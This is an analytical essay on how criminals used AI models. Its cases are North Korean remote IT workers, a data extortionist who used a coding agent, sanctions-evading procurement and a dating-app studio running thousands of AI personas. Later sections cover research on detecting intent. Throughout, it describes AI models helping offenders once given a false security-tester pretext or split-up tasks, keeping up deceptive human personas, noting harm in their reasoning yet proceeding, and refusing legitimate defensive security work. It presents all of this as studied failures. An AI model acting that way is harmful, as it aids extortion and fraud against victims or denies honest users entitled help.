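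The difference is in the contract and the payment. The shop agreed to hire the man in Ohio, who lent his name and bank account. Koh said that some of his Western collaborators took commissions of 30% or more, and that workers received 10% of their revenue. At 30%, the man in Ohio keeps $1,800 of the $6,000 and sends on $4,200. If the manager calculates the 10% from that amount, the programmer gets $420 and the organisation above him gets $3,780. The shop paid the going rate for a working checkout page and unknowingly sent money to a government under sanctions.

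Asking the programmer for his name would not help the model much, because he would give the name on the contract. A video call might not help the shop either, because in the arrangement Koh described, the man on the contract is real and can attend meetings himself while someone else writes the code.

Elementary questions would not reliably distinguish the two contractors either. A programmer in Brazil or Vietnam who works legally under his own name may also ask what ^_^ means or how to use Outlook. The prompts that Anthropic published to show dependence are therefore weak evidence of fraud.

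### Excuses for calls, hours and locations

The users in OpenAI's February case asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, logging in from countries where they weren't supposed to be, and working irregular hours. These requests reveal more about the worker than a coding task such as fixing a checkout page, because to get a useful excuse, the user has to tell the model at least part of what he is hiding, and often what his employer believes instead.

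Irregular hours are one example. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so a programmer in China who claims to live in New York would have to work from nine at night until five in the morning to keep normal office hours. If he sleeps during some of that time, or has a second job, he will miss messages while his colleagues think he is at work. He may then ask the model for a reason he was away from his desk at eleven in the morning. That excuse draws attention to the mismatch between his hours and his claimed location, which the code he delivers would not show.

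Each of these requests can have a less serious explanation. An employee may work from a holiday flat in Spain without telling his manager, which breaks company rules but doesn't involve a false name. A parent may work odd hours because a child is sick, and someone who dislikes being on camera may want a polite way to avoid it. People with two legitimate remote jobs may also need to explain absences.

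The wording of a request can help show whether the user is deceiving his employer. Someone who writes "I'm in Spain this week, how do I ask my manager whether that's allowed?" wants to tell his employer the truth, while someone who asks for a technical-sounding reason why his login came from Spain wants the employer to believe something false. The second request is good evidence of deception, but it doesn't show that the user is North Korean or has a false identity. The evidence is much stronger if the same account also contains an invented work history under the name the employer knows.

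The presence of excuses is stronger evidence than their absence. Fortune reports that some North Korean workers do join their teams' video meetings, so they don't need to explain avoiding them. An operator can also write his own excuses or reuse one that worked before. Flare found a message in which a worker seemed to advise putting off face-to-face meetings for as long as possible before quitting, which suggests that the workers also discuss these problems with each other.

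OpenAI did not publish the wording of the requests for excuses or say how many users made them. If only a few did, searching for such requests would miss most users in these schemes, whose conversations might contain only tickets and code.

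## Data extortion carried out with a coding agent

The suspected North Korean workers mostly used AI to do work their employers had asked for, whereas GTG-2002, the extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report, only pretended to be a hired security tester.

Anthropic calls GTG-2002's use of Claude Code "vibe hacking", after vibe coding, in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and pays little attention to the code the model writes. GTG-2002 could likewise give the agent a goal and leave many of the steps to it. Anthropic divides the operation into five phases: finding targets, gaining access, preparing malicious software, taking and sorting data, and writing the demands.

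### The instruction file

GTG-2002's instruction file held his methods, his claim to be testing under support contracts, and his rules for deciding which targets to attack first. Anthropic published a simulated version with bracketed descriptions in place of the sensitive parts. In it, the user asks for replies in Russian, lists methods for each stage of an intrusion, gives a seven-step checklist for every new network, and reminds the agent to be stealthy and create few files.

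Much of this could appear in an honest tester's file. Testers use checklists and keep logs, and some clients hire them to find out whether staff would notice an intruder, which requires stealth. But testers' instructions should also name the client and say which systems they may attack and when, because attacking anyone else's systems is a crime. The simulated file contains no such limits, although Anthropic removed so much detail that the original may have had some. A support contract is also an odd source of permission, because it normally covers maintenance and repairs. A company that wanted its supplier to break into its network would usually sign a separate agreement.

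### Finding targets and getting in

To find targets, the agent scanned thousands of systems that let employees log in to an organisation's network remotely. It identified vulnerable ones and sorted them by country and technology. GTG-2002 supplied the rules for ranking them. Anthropic describes his targeting as opportunistic, meaning that he went after whoever was exposed. This would explain why the affected organisations were so varied. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

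A hired tester also scans systems, but he starts with a client and scans that client's systems. GTG-2002 scanned first and then worked out whose systems he had found. In one of Anthropic's simulated summaries, his initial request is to connect to several remote-access points and identify the organisations behind them, which a hired tester would normally know already. Academic researchers sometimes scan large parts of the internet without a client to measure how many systems are out of date, so a broad scan can have an innocent explanation, but these researchers don't normally log in to the systems they find.

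GTG-2002 apparently supplied at least some of the access himself. Another simulated summary mentions access details the user provided, and according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), he began with compromised remote-access connections. Once he was in a network, the agent identified the most important servers, collected passwords and helped him reach other machines. Anthropic sometimes writes that the agent carried out operations itself and sometimes that it gave guidance, so it is unclear how many of the commands he typed himself.

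An authorised tester would ask for all of this help too, so at this point only the owner's consent separates him from GTG-2002.

### Preparing software and taking the data

The agent also altered an existing program and wrote a new one so that victims' security software would not recognise either as a threat. When an attempt failed, it suggested another approach. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-2002 reported the failures or the agent detected them. Some security testers want the same kind of software, because a client may ask whether its defences would catch a determined intruder. A request for such software is more alarming than a request to list the computers on a network, but it doesn't reliably distinguish testers from thieves on its own.

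The agent then extracted data from organisations including a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. It took social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by American arms-export controls, and organised thousands of individual records by person. GTG-2002's role was to specify what he wanted, and in the simulated summaries he asks for financial systems, citizens' records and access to the computers of an organisation's leaders.

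To prove that an intruder could reach the patient records, a tester needs only a screenshot or a few entries with the names blacked out. Copying thousands of records creates a new risk for the client and may break privacy law, so bulk copying is strong evidence against the cover story. It isn't conclusive, because a client may want to know whether anyone would notice a large transfer, though a tester can use invented data for that. A tester also has no reason to sort the records by how much money they might bring in.

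One simulated summary, about a government financial institution, describes the main focus as a security assessment and lists evidence of access much as a security tester's report would. But it gives the ultimate goal as demonstrating complete control "for extortion purposes", and it ends with advice for the negotiation, such as stressing the institution's government status and the risk to its operating licence. If the original messages were similar, the agent itself wrote text that contained both the cover story and the real aim.

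### Profit plans and ransom notes

After sorting the data, the agent wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out ways to make money from each victim. The simulated example concerns an organisation that depends on donations. It first lists the stolen data, which includes information on the budget, cash and investments, salaries by department, and donors' names and giving history. It then compares four options: demanding money from the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, threatening major donors individually, or combining these and falling back on a sale if the organisation refuses to pay. The plan recommends approaching the organisation first.

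The plan also estimates the chance of success and the likely revenue. These estimates deserve little trust, because good ones would require knowing how often similar victims pay, and Anthropic doesn't say that the agent had this information. In a separate espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Even a made-up probability could affect what the extortionist did if he believed it.

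The ransom notes drew on the same analysis. They contained the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and threats based on the regulations that applied to its industry. They gave each victim its own contact address and 48 to 72 hours to pay, with penalties that grew over time. The notes appeared when the victims' machines started up. Anthropic doesn't list what GTG-2002 contributed here, but he needed some way to collect the money, and one simulated text mentions a cryptocurrency wallet ready to receive it.

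In the simulated note to a defence contractor, the extortionist threatens to send stolen files to regulators, competitors and the press, and presents his price as a fraction of what the company would otherwise lose. In return for payment, he promises to delete the data, keep the matter confidential and provide a security assessment, the kind of report a security tester would write. He had posed as a tester to get the agent's help.

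### Where the cover story fails

The profit plan rules out security testing as an explanation. A tester might list the records he could reach and estimate what a breach would cost his client, and that part of his report could resemble the plan's inventory. But a client has no use for a comparison between selling its donor list and blackmailing the donors. Every option in the plan also makes money at the client's expense, so the user could not be asking on the client's behalf.

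The ransom note comes later and, taken alone, is slightly more ambiguous, because organisations rehearse for extortion and a consultant might write a realistic note for the exercise. The consultant wouldn't need real employees' records or a working payment address, but a model that received only the request for a note might not have enough information to distinguish real details from invented ones.

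By the time the user asks the agent for a profit plan, he has already stolen the data, so refusing can hinder the extortion but not prevent the theft. The agent had earlier reasons to doubt him, because he scanned before he had a client, asked which organisations he had reached and copied far more data than a security test requires. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but it is hard to think of one that covers all three.

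GTG-2002 may also have stated his intentions. One of Anthropic's simulated summaries lists, among the user's requests, turning access into money, setting up anonymous channels for extortion and moving on to the next victim. If he typed something similar, nobody needed to infer his purpose from the technical steps. But a summary covers past work, so it doesn't show whether he said this before or after the break-ins.

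### Seventeen organisations and an unknown income

Anthropic's full report says that at least 17 organisations were potentially affected in about a month. Anthropic's shorter announcement, quoted in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (Schneier, 2025), says that the criminal "targeted" at least 17. The campaign group Public Citizen went further in *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait* and claimed that he had extorted at least 17 companies. Anthropic didn't say how many of the organisations received a demand, and some of them were government bodies and religious institutions rather than companies.

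The month Anthropic meant is also uncertain. The August report refers to "the last month", but in November Anthropic dated its findings to June. A news article listed under *Incident 1201* in the AI Incident Database places the operation in July. The database's three reports on the incident are Anthropic's announcement and two news articles about what Anthropic disclosed, so they don't confirm it independently.

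Anthropic says in one passage that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. The range may describe only typical demands, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, give an average or say whether anyone paid. Multiplying any of these figures by the 17 organisations wouldn't produce a meaningful total, because some may never have received a note and others may have ignored it. Anthropic didn't name the victims, who could clear up much of this.

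### ShinyHunters affiliates and a bug-bounty hunter

Criminals kept using Claude for data extortion after Anthropic banned GTG-2002's accounts and began developing an automated classifier to catch similar activity. In September 2026, Anthropic described several clusters of users, together labelled GTG-50014, whom it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it. The suspected affiliates had their own tools and routines, but Anthropic considers them part of the same operation.

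Like GTG-2002, the affiliates took whatever opportunities they found. One French-speaking operator ran an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. These credentials gave him access to other companies. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay.

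Another affiliate broke into a software provider to reach its customers. The affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of them, then collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. A cover story about testing the provider's security would fail sooner here than it did for GTG-2002. The provider can let a tester attack its own systems, but it can't normally give permission on behalf of 200 other organisations, so taking their data would be suspicious even if the provider had hired the attacker.

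One attacker in the group claimed to have had a kind of permission through bug-bounty programmes, which many companies run to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, as long as they follow certain rules. He said he had collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he also broke into and extorted. He also appears to have gathered other people's bug reports to research his targets.

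If, as he claimed, the companies had invited outsiders to look for flaws and paid him for finding some, checking whether he was a security researcher would not have exposed him. A request for help in finding a flaw may look identical whether the person plans to report it for a bounty or exploit it for a ransom. He still broke the rules of bounty programmes by stealing customers' data and demanding money for it. But Anthropic reports the payments only as his claim, and doesn't say whether he reported the flaws before or after the extortion, or whether they were the ones he had used to break in.

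The bounties were small compared with the ransoms that data thieves ask for. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. Anthropic says he sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either through extortion or by selling it on criminal forums, but doesn't report that he received any money. The upper figure is five times the top of GTG-2002's stated range. The higher price may reflect a richer victim or more valuable data, so it doesn't show that AI made extortion more lucrative.

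GTG-50020 then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once and adapting it slightly for each. He also used access keys stolen from one company to continue his attacks at its expense. He said his goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic, but he failed.

### How much of the extortion did AI run?

In August 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" for GTG-2002. Its examples are mostly tactical: how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Strategic decisions are about what kind of crime to commit, whom to attack and how to make money from it.

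GTG-2002 had settled several of those before the agent started work. He had chosen data extortion and written down his methods and his rules for ranking targets. The agent had more influence over the money, because it analysed victims' finances to work out a ransom and recommended one way of profiting over others. But a plan with four options and a recommendation is written for someone who will choose between them. Anthropic doesn't say whether he accepted every recommendation without much thought, in which case it would be reasonable to say that the agent was making the decisions in practice, or often overruled it, which would make the agent closer to an adviser.

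Three months later, Anthropic described the case differently, writing that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". This description came in its November report on GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the agent's role in August, when GTG-2002 was the most striking case in its report, and the human's role in November, when GTG-2002 was the less autonomous comparison. The safest reading, which both accounts support, is that the agent did much of the work inside the networks under a person's direction.

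By September 2026, Anthropic had more cases to compare. It found that some operations, including GTG-50014 and GTG-50020, now ran for hours or days with little supervision, but that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they stole and reviewing the results. This finding is about other offenders, so it can't prove what GTG-2002 did. But if criminals with more autonomous systems were still making these decisions themselves in 2026, he is less likely to have handed them over a year earlier.

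They have practical reasons to keep them, since a badly chosen victim may attract the police and a demand that is too high may bring in nothing. The agent's results also need checking. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that in the GTG-1002 case a person had to review the list of systems Claude had found before Claude could attack them. One of GTG-50020's workflows re-tested any access his agents reported gaining.

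Some outside accounts of the case claimed more than Anthropic had in August. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* described attacks that AI orchestrated "often without human intervention", but in this case the criminal wrote the instructions and supplied access. SecurityWeek compared the case to an academic prototype that, once running, relies on AI to search a computer, plan an attack and write a personalised extortion note. It reported that Claude Code had performed all the activities the prototype was designed for, but the prototype's possible attacks include encrypting files, which GTG-2002 did not do.

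Other reactions concerned how new or widespread the danger was. Schneier called the case "scary" and a significant improvement on what had been possible a few years earlier, while a reader commenting under his post suspected that Anthropic was overselling its product. In BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*, the cybercrime adviser Alina Timofeeva warned that attackers need less and less time to exploit a weakness. Geoff White, who co-presents a podcast on North Korean hacking, responded to the larger claims by saying that AI was not yet creating "entirely new crimewaves" and that many break-ins still relied on phishing emails and known types of software flaws. Anthropic's later cases support both Timofeeva and White. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, but none of the operations depended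 on a wholly new technique.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) makes the most detailed sceptical case, using a collection of more than 100 million posts to study criminal forums and chat channels. The researchers found that AI coding tools mostly helped already skilled people, and mostly with ordinary programming, while beginners got little out of them compared with ready-made scripts. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major developments, and they call "vibe hacking" a misleading term because most of the work is fairly basic programming.

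That objection is only partly right about GTG-2002. Helping someone move through a network he has broken into is hacking in the ordinary sense. The forum study excludes organised crime groups and state hackers, and it would miss a criminal who doesn't discuss his methods online. It is good evidence that agents had not transformed everyday cybercrime by early 2026, but it can't show that a particular extortionist gained little from using an agent.

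Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal businesses depend heavily on dull administrative work, and that AI is likely to help with it. This plausibly explains where GTG-2002 gained most. Much of the operation was work of this kind, such as reading the files of many organisations, picking out the salaries and donors, and writing a different letter to each victim. That would take one person a long time by hand, and the agent could do it without great technical skill.

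Before coding agents existed, a lone criminal could already buy stolen access from one specialist and ready-made tools from another. A fair test of Anthropic's claim that one operator with AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team would therefore compare that operator with a criminal who bought those services, and Anthropic doesn't make that comparison. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly pointed out in CyberScoop's article on the espionage campaign that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have handled. Outsiders know even less about GTG-2002, because Anthropic gave no estimate of how much of the work the operator did himself.

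An agent can increase the harm even if it makes no strategic decisions. Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so more victims become worth attacking. In an invented example, a small charity has a 5% chance of paying a $75,000 ransom, which makes the attempt worth $3,750 on average. A criminal who needs $5,000 worth of skilled labour to break in, sort the files and write the demand will leave the charity alone. If an agent reduces that cost to $500, he can expect to gain $3,250, so the charity becomes worth attacking even though he still chooses every target himself.

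## What an AI model can tell about intent from the conversation

An AI model has to decide whether to help before anybody has investigated the user. It bases that decision on the text and images it has received. These always include the request and usually include the earlier turns of the conversation. The user may also have attached files, such as a CV or a folder of code. There may also be standing instructions, either in an instruction file like GTG-2002's or in a system prompt, which is text that a company building an app on a model puts before every conversation. A coding agent also has the results of its own actions, such as a list of the computers on a network it has just searched.

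The user supplies most of the conversation, and the model usually can't check a name, a contract or a client's permission. An agent with web access can find out whether a company exists, but not whether that company agreed to let somebody attack its network. The results of the agent's own commands are more useful, because the user didn't write them. For example, if a user claims to be testing the network of his employer, a furniture shop, and the agent finds patient records on it, those records are evidence against his claim.

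### Which facts can appear in a conversation

An AI model can hardly confirm a user's identity from a conversation, because the user supplies the name, the CV and even the passport scan, and an operator with stolen papers can supply all of them. The model can still find good reason to doubt an identity when details conflict, such as two different careers under one name.

A claim of authorisation sometimes includes details that an AI agent can check. An honest security tester can paste in his agreement with the client, including the dates and systems it covers, and the agent can compare those systems with the ones he asks it to attack. A thief can forge an agreement, but any request outside its terms would then contradict it. Whether the agreement is real or forged, the agent can't confirm the owner's consent from the conversation alone.

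The model learns how the result will be used only if the user says so or asks for help with the next step. Sometimes the user doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's aim. A contractor building a web page for a company he has never met may not know what the page is for either, so asking about his intentions wouldn't help the model even though he would answer honestly.

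### From weak to strong evidence

The type of task is the weakest evidence of intent. The suspected North Korean workers mostly wanted help with website code, as many honest programmers do. Network defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers, so even security work, which sounds more alarming, is weak evidence.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate security requests. It analysed 2,390 exchanges from an American college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that left out the useful detail. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The refusal rate was highest,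 at 43.8%, when students asked for help with hardening a system, which means making it more difficult to break into. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but attackers and defenders still use many of the same words.

An unverified claim of authority, such as GTG-2002's claim to have support contracts, is only slightly better evidence, because anyone can make one. The Chinese group GTG-1002 used a similar pretext in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part in the attacks, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases.

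Honest testers also claim authority, which is a problem for a model that treats such claims as suspicious. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students who mentioned their authority, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for students who didn't. When the researchers removed the claim and tried again, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. If they re-ran only the requests that a model had already refused, some of that drop may be chance, because models sometimes answer on a second attempt. Counting the claim against someone would make sense only if attackers claimed authority more often than honest testers do, and the study can't show whether they do because it includes no attackers.

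A user's claims give the model something to check his files and requests against. A contradiction is considerably stronger evidence than the claim alone, as when an applicant asks which country his own university is in. The model can notice a contradiction by comparing the two pieces of text, without outside help. There may still be an innocent explanation, as there may be for the applicant's question.

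GTG-1002's pretext also fit some of its work poorly. According to Anthropic, Claude sorted one victim's data by its value as intelligence, which a company would have no reason to ask of a security tester.

Anthropic says that each technical task looked legitimate on its own and that Claude lacked the wider context. This is probably true of many of the tasks. But the same report describes Claude tracking operations over several days and writing detailed records of the attacks, including the passwords it had collected. Some of its sessions may therefore have contained enough to raise doubts about whether the work was legitimate. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic published no transcripts. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

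A conversation gives the strongest evidence of intent when it explicitly shows that the result will be used for a crime. One example is GTG-2002's plans to profit from his victims' stolen data.

An AI model can infer much less from the absence of evidence of malicious intent than from its presence. Writing about biological research, Anthropic argues that offenders who are open about their malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones know that AI developers are looking for it. A model that refused only users who admitted malicious intent would mainly stop careless offenders.

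### The purchasing manager who explained himself to his director

Some careful offenders still reveal what they are doing, because someone else needs to understand it. GTG-27006 was a user in Russia who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He had Claude look for suppliers, draft emails in English, Chinese and Russian asking for quotes, and write formal tender documents. Claude also worked with software that operated a web browser for him to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merge them into spreadsheets. The goods included German-made instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrews.

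Anthropic says this kind of purchasing is particularly hard to identify because each of these requests seemed "individually mundane". Companies everywhere ask for quotes and compare suppliers. The goods have civilian uses as well as military ones, and the manager claimed that the magnetic instruments were for biomedical work. Anthropic assessed that he was buying for Russian government and defence customers, though it couldn't confirm the final customer for some orders.

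In his emails to suppliers, the buyer said he worked in foreign outreach at an unnamed research organisation and asked for delivery to Russia. That is odd, but suppliers receive plenty of vague emails from honest buyers. The briefings he wrote for his director with Claude's help were much more revealing. In them, he cited the European trade controls that blocked direct supply and explained how the goods would reach a Russian recipient through another country, which he called a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". He openly described this route as a way to evade the controls.

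A model given only the manager's ordinary request for a quote could not reasonably have worked out the scheme, but his briefing made it plain. Like the suspected IT workers who wanted excuses for their bosses, he had to reveal what he was hiding to get useful text. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to the briefings, or whether the manager wrote them in the same conversations as his requests to suppliers.

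### 4,700 people who did not exist

Claude had far less evidence of intent in its conversations with GTG-15001, an app studio based in China. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 per person on average.

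A customer in the United States swiped through profiles. About three quarters were Claude personas and the rest were real people, and he had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and he paid for more with coins he bought in the app, so the studio had a reason to keep him talking. Its software also generated fake likes and profile visitors, and recorded which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

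The real people were gig workers who joined by invitation. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video calls and following customers back on social media, which made the app seem authentic. For each message, a small model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid workers for each message, call and follow. It used yet another model to produce profile pictures, so no single AI developer had the whole operation on its service.

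According to Anthropic, the system prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Companion apps are legal, and their users know they are chatting with an invented character. Their makers also want the character to have a past, a personality and a reason to write again tomorrow. GTG-15001 differed from these apps in what the customer believed, which he had learned from the studio's advertising and not from the conversation.

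Anthropic's description fits the prompt's general appearance better than it fits some of the details. The prompt instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each customer through a fixed series of conversational stages. An honest companion app might include any of these instructions to keep a story going. But a customer who earnestly asks whether he is talking to a real person probably hasn't chosen to talk to a machine, so that question would have been a clue. It would have been only a modest one, because people who know they are role-playing also ask their characters whether they are real.

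The sessions in which the studio built its apps may have contained better evidence of intent. Code that generates fake likes is hard to explain in an honest dating service, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote it.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested a similar deception, romance baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection before steering them towards a fake investment. In a controlled experiment, 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one a language model, and 46% installed an app when the model suggested it, compared with 18% when the human did. The researchers also gave a similar prompt to three models from different developers and asked each one five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times. The models kept up the human persona all 300 times.

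The same researchers then checked whether commercial content filters would detect such a scam. Because they couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, they had a model write 250 week-long dialogues and asked experts in these scams to review a sample. The dialogues covered the friendly stages and stopped before any request for money. Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2.0% of the romance dialogues. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the most romance dialogues, 18.8%, but the researchers counted all of these flags as false positives because the tool had flagged innocuous messages for unrelated reasons. For example, it had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

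The filters examined one message at a time, and most of the messages had nothing wrong with them. Someone reading the whole week's messages might still have noticed the scam. The result does suggest that the scam is hard to detect in its friendly stages. The researchers expect a human scammer to handle the request for money, possibly without any AI, so the model's developer might never receive the most incriminating part of the conversation.

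### Failing to notice and failing to act

In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled from GTG-15001, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, the text it writes for itself before replying, but then stayed in character and didn't refuse. Some of these customers had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic doesn't quote the reasoning, so it may have been about the customer's distress and not the fraud.

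In these cases, the model has already written down that somebody may come to harm but doesn't act on it. Ordinary failures are different because the model hasn't detected the deception, so more information might help, such as a description of how the studio advertised its apps. An investigator who reads only the replies can't tell the two kinds of failure apart, because the persona keeps chatting in both.

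*SEAM* (2026) measured this gap in agents that operate a computer through its screens. In each task, an agent received an emailed request and worked through several pages before confirming an action. The relevant facts included a note on record about the person concerned. Each harmful task was paired with a nearly identical harmless one. The researchers also showed the same model the same pages separately and asked whether it should proceed or stop. Each model set-up had 900 tasks.

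When asked about the harmful tasks, models that reasoned before answering chose to stop on 90 to 97% of them. As agents, they went ahead with 18 to 51% of the harms, and in 81 to 89% of those cases they had chosen to stop when asked. Part of the gap may come from the question, since asking whether anything is wrong strongly hints that something might be. But *SEAM* found that agents often flagged the harm in their own reasoning during the task and confirmed the action anyway. Models that didn't reason first read the individual facts correctly but didn't notice the harm because they failed to combine them.

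When asked directly, the reasoning models also answered that 9 to 15% of the harmless twins, the legitimate tasks that looked like harmful ones, should be stopped. If every agent acted on its own answer, it would prevent most of the harm in the test but block about one in eight of these legitimate tasks.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar gap in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The study measured how often a model recognised a practice as wrong but still gave substantial guidance on carrying it out. This happened in 4% of cases about trafficking, 13% about corruption, 39% about labour abuses and 79% about surveillance. The models judged the practice and helped with it in response to differently framed questions, so they didn't necessarily object and comply in the same answer. Still, the high figures mean that a model's ability to identify a wrong is a bad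 guide to whether it will refuse to assist.

A model can also notice a warning sign and then explain it away. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which classifies harmful patterns in models' reasoning, calls this "intent rationalization". The model assumes a charitable account of who is asking and why, then treats it as permission. The label doesn't apply if the reasoning still treats the user's purpose as uncertain. An agent could have reasoned this way about GTG-2002's support contracts, though Anthropic did not publish Claude's reasoning. The label is hard to apply fairly in ambiguous cases. Most people who claim to be testers presumably are, so a charitable reading is often correct, and the written reasoning behind a sensible judgement may look much like an excuse.

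### Reading the whole conversation

Models and filters that assess one step at a time are poorly suited to detecting a crime made of ordinary steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested this weakness with harmful tasks made up of steps that each appear legitimate. In one set-up, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model running inside Claude Code completed 73.63% of the tasks. This figure doesn't show what Claude would have done with the same software.

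The alternative is to judge the conversation as a whole. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that does this for people who may be the targets of a scam. It first assesses a chat after three messages, then again every five messages if nothing seems wrong or every two if the risk seems high. Instead of rereading everything, it keeps a running summary. It checks this summary for signs that might be harmless in one message but worrying after two weeks of flattery, such as an identity that changes, pressure to keep a secret, a move to another channel or a request for money.

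The detector correctly classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations covering eight kinds of scam, and identified all 83 conversations in a separate collection of romance frauds. The filters in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* did far worse, but their dialogues left out the request for money, which is one of the signs Adnan and colleagues use. The detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of general harmless chats and 6.6% of harmless chats that resembled scams. The second figure is 5 chats out of 76, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. It is still the more relevant figure here, because honest job seekers and security testers resemble offenders much more closely than people in general chats do.

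On a larger scale, *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a simpler method for detecting jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. The method scores each message for suspicious phrases and combines the worst score with the build-up over the conversation. Of the 10,654 conversations tested, 588 were attacks. The method caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Some of these false alarms were ordinary roleplay in which the user had told the model to stay in character. A detector like this could therefore flag honest companion apps for the same features that made GTG-15001's prompt look normal.

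Even with a false positive rate of 1.20%, most flags can be wrong when attacks are rare. About one conversation in 18 in that test was an attack, so four out of five flags were correct. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, the same method would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations, but it would also flag about 1,200 harmless conversations. Only 7% of its flags would be correct.

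A detector's false alarm rate can also change with the test used to set its threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) ran several detectors on about 1,000 ordinary chat sessions, after setting each one to catch 90% of the risky conversations in a separate test. Some flagged none of the ordinary sessions. Another flagged 11.6%, which rose to 20.0% when the researchers set its threshold using a reworded version of the same test. A developer that relied on the lower figure might get nearly twice as many false alarms as it expected. The researchers had also removed sessions containing known unsafe keywords, so the false alarm rate could be higher for honest security work, which is full of such words.

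A fair test would include honest users whose work also comes in many small parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach, with 582 harmful goals and 583 harmless ones, each broken into a series of 3 to 13 requests, typically seven. In one version, harmless requests also appear among the harmful ones, as they would in the history of someone who uses the same chatbot for everything. A monitor then has to identify which requests belong together, and it can't treat a conversation as suspicious just because it has many steps.

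Even a good monitor of this kind would struggle to detect a competent false applicant who asks only for working code, and never for a false biography or an excuse. A scammer eventually has to ask his victim for money, and someone trying to jailbreak a model has to push against its rules, but this applicant's requests contain no comparable sign of intent.

The relevant evidence may also be spread across several conversations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but refused less consistently when the developer split the work across sessions. Anthropic also considers it impossible to reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical biology work that could be used for good or harm. It argues that deciding whom to trust with such help requires information about the account and the institution behind it, which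 a model doesn't get from the conversation alone.

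## How AI developers found these operations

An AI developer's investigators can use account details and reports from other companies, which the model doesn't receive in a conversation. Several of the investigations began with such information rather than with anything the user had asked the model.

### Where the first leads came from

Anthropic found its first suspected North Korean IT workers through public reporting on the scheme, then used intelligence that other organisations had shared privately to find more of their accounts. It doesn't say which reports it used or how many accounts it found through each source.

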